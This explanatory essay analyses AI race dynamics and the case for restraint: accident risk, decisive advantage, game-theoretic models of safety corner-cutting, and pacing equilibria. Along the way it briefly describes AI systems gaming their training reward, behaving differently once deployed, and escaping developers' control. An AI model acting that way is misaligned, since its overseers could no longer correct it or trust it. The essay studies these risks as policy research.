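# Accident risk and decisive advantage as reasons for restraint in the race to advanced AI

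## Two reasons not to race: accidents and decisive advantage

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. Governments are most concerned with the race between the United States and China. Its supposed goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, researchers disagree about when anyone will, and nobody can be certain that it is possible. Washington has nonetheless adopted the language of a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026)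 find it far from clear that China is racing towards the same goal, but they warn that American talk of a race could push it to start.

The alternative is restraint, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly or stopping at some level, either alone or by agreement. One argument for restraint is that an accident with a powerful system could ruin every country at once, whoever built it. The other is that a system that works as its builders intend could give its owner power over everyone else. A government may accept either argument and reject the other.

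### The accident argument

Accident risk is the chance that an advanced AI system causes catastrophic harm that nobody intended. It includes loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The argument from accident risk to restraint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An advanced AI system may fail catastrophically.
2. Making a system safe costs time.
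3. Rivalry makes time expensive, because a developer that stops to test may lose to one that does not.
4. The harm from a catastrophic failure falls on everyone, careful developers included.
5. All developers would therefore do better if they all held back than if they all raced.

The claim that AI may fail catastrophically is a forecast, and there is no past catastrophe of this kind to check it against. It rests on how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for doing what its trainers want. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Even when a system does the right thing, its trainers largely do not know why, and it could behave quite differently once in use. Estimates of how likely this is to end in disaster usually come from surveys, which measure how worried researchers are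 and so provide some evidence of the danger without measuring it directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad.

The other premises were developed over about a decade. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the founding formal model, in which teams cut corners on safety to develop or release a system first.

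Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, applied a related worry to the armed forces in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepts the reasons why the American military pursues technological superiority, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. From the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, he expects complex and opaque new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody designed. He predicts that the American security establishment will lose control of its creations a number of times. A technological lead may deter an enemy, but deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Other countries also acquire new technologies soon after their invention, and many will spend less on safety. If one of them releases a pathogen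 or an AI system by mistake, it could affect the United States too. Danzig thinks the customary safeguard of keeping a human in the loop offers small and shrinking benefits.

He wants the United States to help its opponents control their own systems through agreed reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. These measures fall short of restraint, and the case for a joint slowdown also needs the premises about what a competitor gives up for safety.

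Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply those premises to companies. They define responsible development as testing a system while building it, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. A less careful company can put that money and time into moving faster. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they do not race one another to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize companies in established industries for their failures. These penalties are weaker for AI developers because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regulators and even the developers struggle to measure it, and much of the harm falls on third parties, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. The problem is worse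 between states, since no regulator has authority over them.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming it is valuable to come first. Latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if coming first is worth little, there is little reason to hurry. The race may also have no end, in which case the leader has to keep defending its lead. Askell and colleagues think the pressure to hurry would remain even then, as long as being ahead is worth something and no one has a lead that others can't close.

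The pressure may not require a real race. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that CNAS (2019) excerpted, the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. The essay dismisses fears of a robot uprising, so its argument does not depend on loss of control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) opens by denying that an AI arms race exists, then warns that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading laboratory, made a case for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Pacing is a mild form of restraint in which developers advance capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up.

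### The decisive-advantage argument

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, nuclear powers included. The argument that starts from it is shorter:

1. The first state to build superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage.
2. No state can accept such an advantage in the hands of a rival.
3. States that see it coming will therefore race to be first, fight to stop the leader, or agree to hold back.

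The claim that the first state to build advanced AI may dominate the rest depends mostly on how fast AI improves. AI systems already help to build other AI systems. If each generation sped up the next, a process that researchers call an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous lead in capability. Rendall and colleagues set out the military worry that the leader could then find and destroy its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would remove the rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which now protects them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these approaches even if a superintelligence were behind them, and others expect spies to erase any lead. But the fear that its deterrent might fail can be enough to make a government act.

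It is harder to judge whether states cannot accept a rival's advantage. States have gone to war to prevent a decisive shift in power, and Rendall and colleagues think they might again, especially if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they also say that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and that it is hard to picture either nuclear power attacking the other over work that looks harmless. Yet the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

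Restraint is only one of the three possible responses, and the premises don't favour it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that America must win, while *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) started from the same assumptions and concluded that nobody should race. The accident argument leads to a less ambiguous conclusion.

Progress in safety would also affect the two arguments differently. If engineers learned to control superintelligence reliably, the accident argument would lose most of its force, but the decisive-advantage argument would become somewhat stronger, because a superintelligence is more useful to its owner, and so more frightening to everyone else, when the owner can control it.

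### Accident, misuse and war

An accident here means harm that nobody intended. Misuse is harm that somebody causes with AI on purpose, as when a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen. War is a decision by governments to fight, and AI can lead to it without malfunctioning or being misused. If one state bombed another's data centres to stop it from developing superintelligence, every AI system involved might be working as intended.

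Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that dividing the risks of AI only into accident and misuse, as many analysts do, leaves no proper place for effects such as the destabilisation of nuclear deterrence. They call such risks structural, because the technology causes harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. The chance that a race leads to war is a structural risk.

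Negligence is hard to classify as either accident or misuse, because a developer that skips a test does so deliberately, even if it never wanted the disaster that follows. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader takes the post to mean that negligent catastrophes fall somewhere between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answers that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Counting negligent disasters as accidents, as Shah does, is more convenient for thinking about races, because the accident argument is largely about corner-cutting, which is negligence almost by definition.

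A single event can fall into both categories. If an automated system misread a radar signal and launched missiles, the result would be both an accident and a war. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. The threat of retaliation may deter an attacker, but it doesn't prevent software faults. Joint safety research helps with those faults without changing the balance of power.

### Two games, and why the difference matters

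Game theorists have two standard models of how joint restraint can fail to happen even when it would be better for everyone. In both, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
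|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI, includes a defence minister who faces this choice over autonomous weapons. Mutual limits would preserve rough parity with the rival, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival sticks to the limits.

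In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two outcomes in the ranking have swapped places. A now prefers restraint if B is restrained, and would race only if it feared that B would race. The game has two stable outcomes: both sides show restraint, or both race. In either case, neither side gains by changing course on its own.

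Accident risk can swap those ranks. If A's hurried system has a high enough chance of escaping everyone's control, beating a restrained rival is worth less to A than a joint halt. The winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win the race safely than to see a rival win it safely, has the opposite effect: the larger it is, the more attractive a lone victory becomes. Roussel and colleagues find that the same race can be either game, depending on these two quantities. They note that critics of a moratorium on superintelligence assume each state would defect. That may be right, but it is a claim about how governments value the outcomes, and calling the situation a "race" does not establish it.

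A calculation that Askell and colleagues use for companies shows what the difference means for an agreement. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, and treat the ranks as amounts. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one eighth. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth exactly 1 more than holding back at every value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will hold back.

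In a trust dilemma, an agreement mainly has to give each side confidence that the other will comply. Even imperfect inspections can do that if they provide reasonable evidence of compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence isn't enough, because a state would cheat even if it were sure its rival would comply. The agreement has to change the incentives by punishing whoever races alone, compensating whoever is left behind, or making joint restraint more rewarding. Askell and colleagues observe that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a trust dilemma, but only some of those that solve a trust dilemma would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

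When the same parties face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, the fear of later retaliation can make cooperation the better choice, and the payoffs come to resemble those of a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast AI progress weakens this mechanism because it makes the contest more like a single round. A decisive advantage could remove it altogether, because a state that broke an agreement and reached superintelligence first might never face retaliation.

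## How rivalry leads developers to cut safety

Developers can cut safety by degrees, for example by running half the tests or releasing a system a month before its safety team is ready. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma leave this out, because a state in those games can only hold back or race. Some economists and political scientists have therefore built models in which each developer chooses an amount of safety. Several of these extend the model in *Racing to the precipice*, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

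### The Armstrong model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

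| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. That victory is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, since this is now the probability that the winning AI is safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever

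*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader would lose the race if it chose a safety level above *D*/*e*, and a lower level would add risk without any benefit. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as *e*. The paper gives the same formula.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. At *e* = 0.5 it chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The lead and the danger of the technology are the same in all these cases. The teams could reach these safety levels without calculating them, by each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut until neither gains by cutting further.

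Enmity (*e*) in this model is the winner's advantage, because a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does. So the standard model of accidents already includes the geopolitical motive. If *e* is 0, no team has a reason to cut corners, however dangerous the technology is and however close the race. The one exception is that when each team knows only its own capability, the paper's formula still leaves weak teams short of complete safety at *e* = 0, even though winning is then worth nothing extra to them.

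Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give two reasons why enmity (*e*) may be high. The first is that the states may already be rivals. The paper's example is the atomic bomb, with which the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is that the technology may matter so much that losing is dangerous. A state that comes second with a new fighter jet is only slightly worse off, even against a bitter enemy. But if a government expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage, its *e* would be high towards almost any competitor.

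*Racing to the precipice* covers enmity only up to *e* = 1, and the later models that use the same measure have the same limit. They therefore exclude any government that would rather risk a catastrophe than live under its rival, because its enmity is above 1.

If enmity leads teams to cut safety, sharing the prize should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away a fraction of its profits. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the good causes that receive the money as highly as its own success, effective enmity falls by half. In the example above, with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, this doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The improvement is smaller if the teams care less about the causes. The pledge's weakness is that the winner might not pay, since a company that had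 built such a system might be able to obstruct the courts. A state with a decisive advantage would be even harder to hold to a promise.

### More teams and better information

The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, so the size of the lead depends on luck, and it calculates the average probability of disaster. A high *µ* means capability matters more than skimping on safety. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest when *µ* is 1, and half as much when *µ* is 2.

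The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster. Each row after the top one changes one number.

| Teams | *e* | *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The direction in which these numbers move matters, but their values are not forecasts for AI, since there is no way to measure *e* or *µ*.

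More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The reason is clearest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. That added danger matters only when the team wins, which happens about half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the field grows, and the teams settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than skimping on safety, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

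The race is at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, as when they know more. This result surprised the three people who found it. But the paper's abstract overstates it by saying that danger increases the more teams know about each other. In the table, learning the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42% when *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, but lowers it from 56% to 42% when *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1.

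Making teams' capabilities public can increase or reduce risk-taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and it can win only if every other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a competitor is close behind, but a leader that is far ahead can take fewer risks.

### Luck and desperate laggards

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, and its probability of winning is

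e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is here the usual mathematical constant and not enmity. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 88% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety returns to *D*/*e*.

Luck makes the race safer for most values of the model's other parameters, because a state gains less from skimping on safety. Luck also changes the result on information. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Whether rivals should show each other their progress therefore depends on how predictable AI research is. Hype can also do harm by convincing governments that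 a bit more effort will certainly win, which gives them more reason to skimp on safety even if the belief is false.

A further result is that both states take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state's precautions slow only itself, while its safety depends partly on the other. Another is that a state less concerned about disasters makes its opponent less careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues have autocracies in mind as the less concerned states, and democracies as the opponents that lower their standards in response.

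Their historical examples are weaker than their mathematics. They note that in 1939–1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published their results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was clearer and funding had grown greatly, and the Americans later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But by then the team had calculated that ignition was improbable, so it is hard to describe the test as skipping a safety check. They also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, so rivalry with Germany can't explain all of its risk-taking.

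*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time between two states that gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt both states.

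Here, unlike in the Armstrong model with public information, a tie is often not the most dangerous position. If enmity is high, the greatest danger can come from a state that is behind but still close enough to win by gambling. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. A state too far behind to win doesn't take the gamble. The leader may respond to a lagging state's gamble by deploying early itself, to end the race before that state causes a disaster.

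Taken literally, this means outsiders could make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull away. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on either, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. That is sensible, because more enmity never lowers the risk in their model, while most of the other parameters can raise or lower it depending on the rest.

### When cheaper safety and cheaper computing backfire

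Stafford and colleagues show that safety research can fail to help in a race because of what they call risk compensation. People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as a driver might speed up after fitting better brakes.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. What the states do depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build. If that chance is above about 20%, both states wait, and if they draw level they use only a weaker version. If it is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. So a research breakthrough that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would make the race as a whole more likely to end in disaster. A further cut from 16% to 6% would help, because the states are already being as reckless as they can be. These figures come from the safest equilibrium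 of the model with particular settings. More generally, a modest improvement in safety may lead a cautious state to go ahead, most likely when enmity is low.

Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Whether a lower price makes the race safer depends on *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and developers respond to a lower price by doubling the computing power they use for each. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds against a disaster improve by about 19%. If *θ* is 2, they worsen by about 29%, because the added performance reduces safety more than the extra safety work improves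 it. In this example, the lower price improves safety only if *θ* is below 1. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, but they acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

They also find that a small subsidy to one developer can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one makes it safer. A large enough subsidy puts the favoured developer so far ahead that the others can't compete, so it can be careful without losing the race. This is the *D*/*e* result again, with the lead coming from the subsidy.

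According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it toward speed. A lone company has no rival to beat to the prize. If a regulator split it in two, with the same engineers and computers in total, each half could hope to take the prize from the other by moving some of its engineers from safety to speed.

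Gan estimates how much of the hurry comes from the prize for arriving first. In his calibrated example, three racing laboratories get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all to the pace best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4%. They race both because each wants the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing these causes, the prize explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe probability. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 44%.

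These percentages are only as reliable as their inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition that made the laboratories race at the speed he had assumed. His result on the number of laboratories depends less on such choices. Each laboratory races harder as rivals join, if the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort stays the same. If every newcomer adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

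### When only the risk-taker pays

All these models treat a disaster as a shared hazard. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains but harms nobody else. Developers compete in pairs, and each tends to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating carefully as in the earlier models.

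Suppose the prize is large and close, and a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% risk of a setback that loses it the prize. Two careful developers share the prize, and we can count each share as 1. A reckless developer competing with a careful one can take the whole prize, which is worth 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 after adjusting for speed and risk, while the careful developer gets almost nothing. Two reckless developers get 1 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being reckless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.6 instead of the 1 they would each get if both were careful.

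Two thresholds mark out the range of risk in which this kind of conflict arises. Let *v* be the speed of reckless development compared with careful development:

- Developers as a group do better by being careful when the risk is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% for *v* = 1.5.
- Careful behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78% for *v* = 1.5.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, safety is better for everyone in the race, but recklessness spreads anyway. At a risk of 70%, a reckless developer gets 0.9 against a careful one, less than the 1 it would get by also being careful, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. Recklessness still spreads because a developer does so badly when it is the only careful one. Regulation could help anywhere in this range, but near the top, assuring developers that others will be careful might be enough.

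More competitors widen the band. A distant prize has the opposite effect from a near one. Profits along the way matter more than winning, and careful developers do well. When risk is low, developers can even be more cautious than is in their own interest.

Some of this depends on debatable assumptions. The careful developer gets no part of the final prize even when its reckless rival fails, which is strange because the survivor of a race usually takes over the market. The band would be narrower if the model allowed for this. In the model, recklessness is best for everyone at risks below 33%, but "everyone" means only the developers, so harm to customers or bystanders doesn't count. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models, nevertheless keeps both the private risk and the 1.5-fold speed.

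In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) defend treating the risk as private. They contrast AI with climate change, arguing that AI's risks fall more on individual developers and users than on everyone together. That may be right for a faulty product, but an accident of that kind would not give one state a reason to worry about another's laboratory.

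In these models, a large enough prize leads developers to cut corners whether a disaster harms only the developer that causes it or all of them. Han and colleagues report that their results for a near prize also hold when the racers share the damage. Stafford and colleagues changed their shared disaster into a private one, and their main findings still held. A shared hazard also gives the other developers a reason to object.

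### Does safety cost speed?

These results all depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. The Armstrong model subtracts safety from a team's score, and Han and colleagues assume that reckless developers work faster. If careful developers were just as fast, rivalry would give developers no reason to cut safety.

The argument that competition conflicts with safety is mostly common sense, since testing takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, but it does not estimate how many.

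One objection is that a developer should gain customers by making its systems dependable, since nobody wants an AI assistant that deletes files. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their model, where *θ* is low or even negative if the market rewards only safe systems. Developers can then compete fiercely without neglecting safety. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it crashed often.

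Yet the same example shows the limits of the reply. As Jensen and colleagues note, a company must still decide whether to let its cars drive themselves only on motorways or in cities as well. City driving makes the car more useful but harder to keep safe. However good the engineering is, the company can still trade some of the safety for performance by letting the system do more.

Customers also reward only the safety they can judge, and Askell and colleagues argued that they can judge little of it in a complex AI model. They notice an assistant's daily mistakes, but not a small chance that a future system will escape its developer's control. A company under commercial pressure could therefore become very good at everyday reliability and still do too little about catastrophic accidents. The two goals overlap somewhat, since a system that follows instructions dependably is both more useful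 and easier to control. The main disagreement is over how far this overlap extends to much more capable systems, and none of these models can settle it, because each assumes an answer.

Safety work might still need time even if it took no resources from other work. In Gan's model, researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by working over time with the systems they already have. A rule that made every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would reduce the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. Slowing down to the joint pace reduces it to 4%. That learning takes time is also an assumption, but a plausible one, and it makes the conflict between safety and speed almost unavoidable, because a developer can't gain a year of experience in a month by hiring more safety researchers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models races over time,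 likewise assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate that no developer can speed up.

Military buyers want reliability as well, but a reliable weapon may be less safe. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. This made the weapons more likely to be fired when he wanted them fired, but Eisenhower knew it also made an unauthorised launch more likely.

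## When shared danger slows a race without an agreement

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot respond to the others, whereas real developers can watch a competitor and change speed when it does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper from September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit would then keep to a safe pace without an agreement or a regulator. They conclude that the companies might, if the danger is great enough and each can see what the other is doing.

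### Two companies and a safety limit

Each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither company can change. The level of safety is roughly the capability of the most advanced AI that people know how to control. While both companies' systems are at or below this level, no disaster can happen. Once the more capable system rises above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

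The hazard, *λ*, is the rate at which the disaster arrives. In the simplest version of the model, it is the same however far AI is ahead of safety. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

A company's profit grows at the rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at the rate *β* as its rival's rises, with *α* larger than *β*. If both companies start at the safety limit and race, each one's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, it grows at *g*(*α* − *β*), and there is no danger. Pacing together therefore costs each company (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in growth and spares it a hazard of *λ*. Both prefer pacing together to racing together once

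*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the companies discount future profits at a rate *r* = 3, the condition implies that both prefer pacing together once the hazard reaches 0.5. The payoffs confirm this. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or 0.400. Racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*), which falls from 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3 to 0.400 at 0.5 and 0.345 at 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh use these settings as an illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI.

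### When a company would actually slow down

Two companies may both prefer pacing and still end up racing. Suppose one company is exactly at the safety limit and 0.1 ahead of a rival that is running at full speed. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it faces no danger while the rival closes the gap, which takes 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth depends on what both companies do after that. Working through the model's formulas gives the leader the following payoffs, again per unit of its current profit:

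| Hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, then both race once level | Leader slows, then both pace once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the leader does best by racing, whatever its rival would do later. Both companies would rather race together than pace together, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The public may not want them to race.

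At 0.9 the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up. This is a trust dilemma.

At 1.2 the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival never would. Slowing costs the leader the growth from its own progress but doesn't change its rival's, so the relevant threshold is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1 in this example. The general result has three parts:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
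- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of what happens is not.

These conditions apply to companies that respond only to the current state of the race. If they can also punish each other for past behaviour, they can sustain pacing in the middle range by each threatening to race forever once the other speeds up. When the hazard is low, every equilibrium is still a race if the companies care little enough about the distant future.

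The result for high danger is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on each company trusting the other to recognize its own interest. If two companies are level and only one slows down, nobody becomes safer, since the other company's system now determines how great the danger is. Slowing down makes sense only because the other company, once ahead, would find it worthwhile to slow down too.

The pacing equilibrium also depends on where the companies start, and it fails if they are already too far above the safety limit. At a hazard of 0.9, two level companies that are more than about 0.06 above the limit do better to race forever than to pause, even though safety would catch up in only about 0.12 units of time. During the pause they would lose growth and still face the danger from the systems they had already built. If AI is already well beyond what people can control, the model gives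 little reason to expect that companies will stop by themselves.

Better safety research can encourage either pacing or racing. If it moves the safety limit faster, pacing sacrifices less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.9 would then rule out unconditional racing. But research that makes AI less dangerous above the limit can do harm. With *g* still at 0.5, if it cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, two companies that had been pacing at no risk would start to race, and with a constant hazard the disaster would eventually happen. This is an extreme form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in their model.

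### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees at once when the other speeds up, so neither can gain a lead by cheating. In practice, developers have more capable systems in their laboratories than they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed delay, *L*, between building a system and deploying it. A company can therefore race in secret for time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but never catches up.

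Under the formulas and settings above, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. With a longer delay, both companies would still prefer joint pacing, but each would break it, so secrecy has turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive any delay if the hazard is 1 or more.

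When developers choose their safety level only once, learning that a rival is close behind could make the leader more reckless. Developers who can respond to each other have more to gain from openness, because it removes the reward for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could work inside a company and report the company's progress before release. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however quickly developers learn of each other's progress, even when the danger is high.

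This version of the model assumes that a system creates danger only after deployment. That assumption fits loss of control badly, because people could lose control of a system while it is still in the laboratory. Secret racing would then endanger the cheater sooner, which might discourage cheating, but it would also endanger everyone else before they knew about the racing.

### Stops that cannot be reversed

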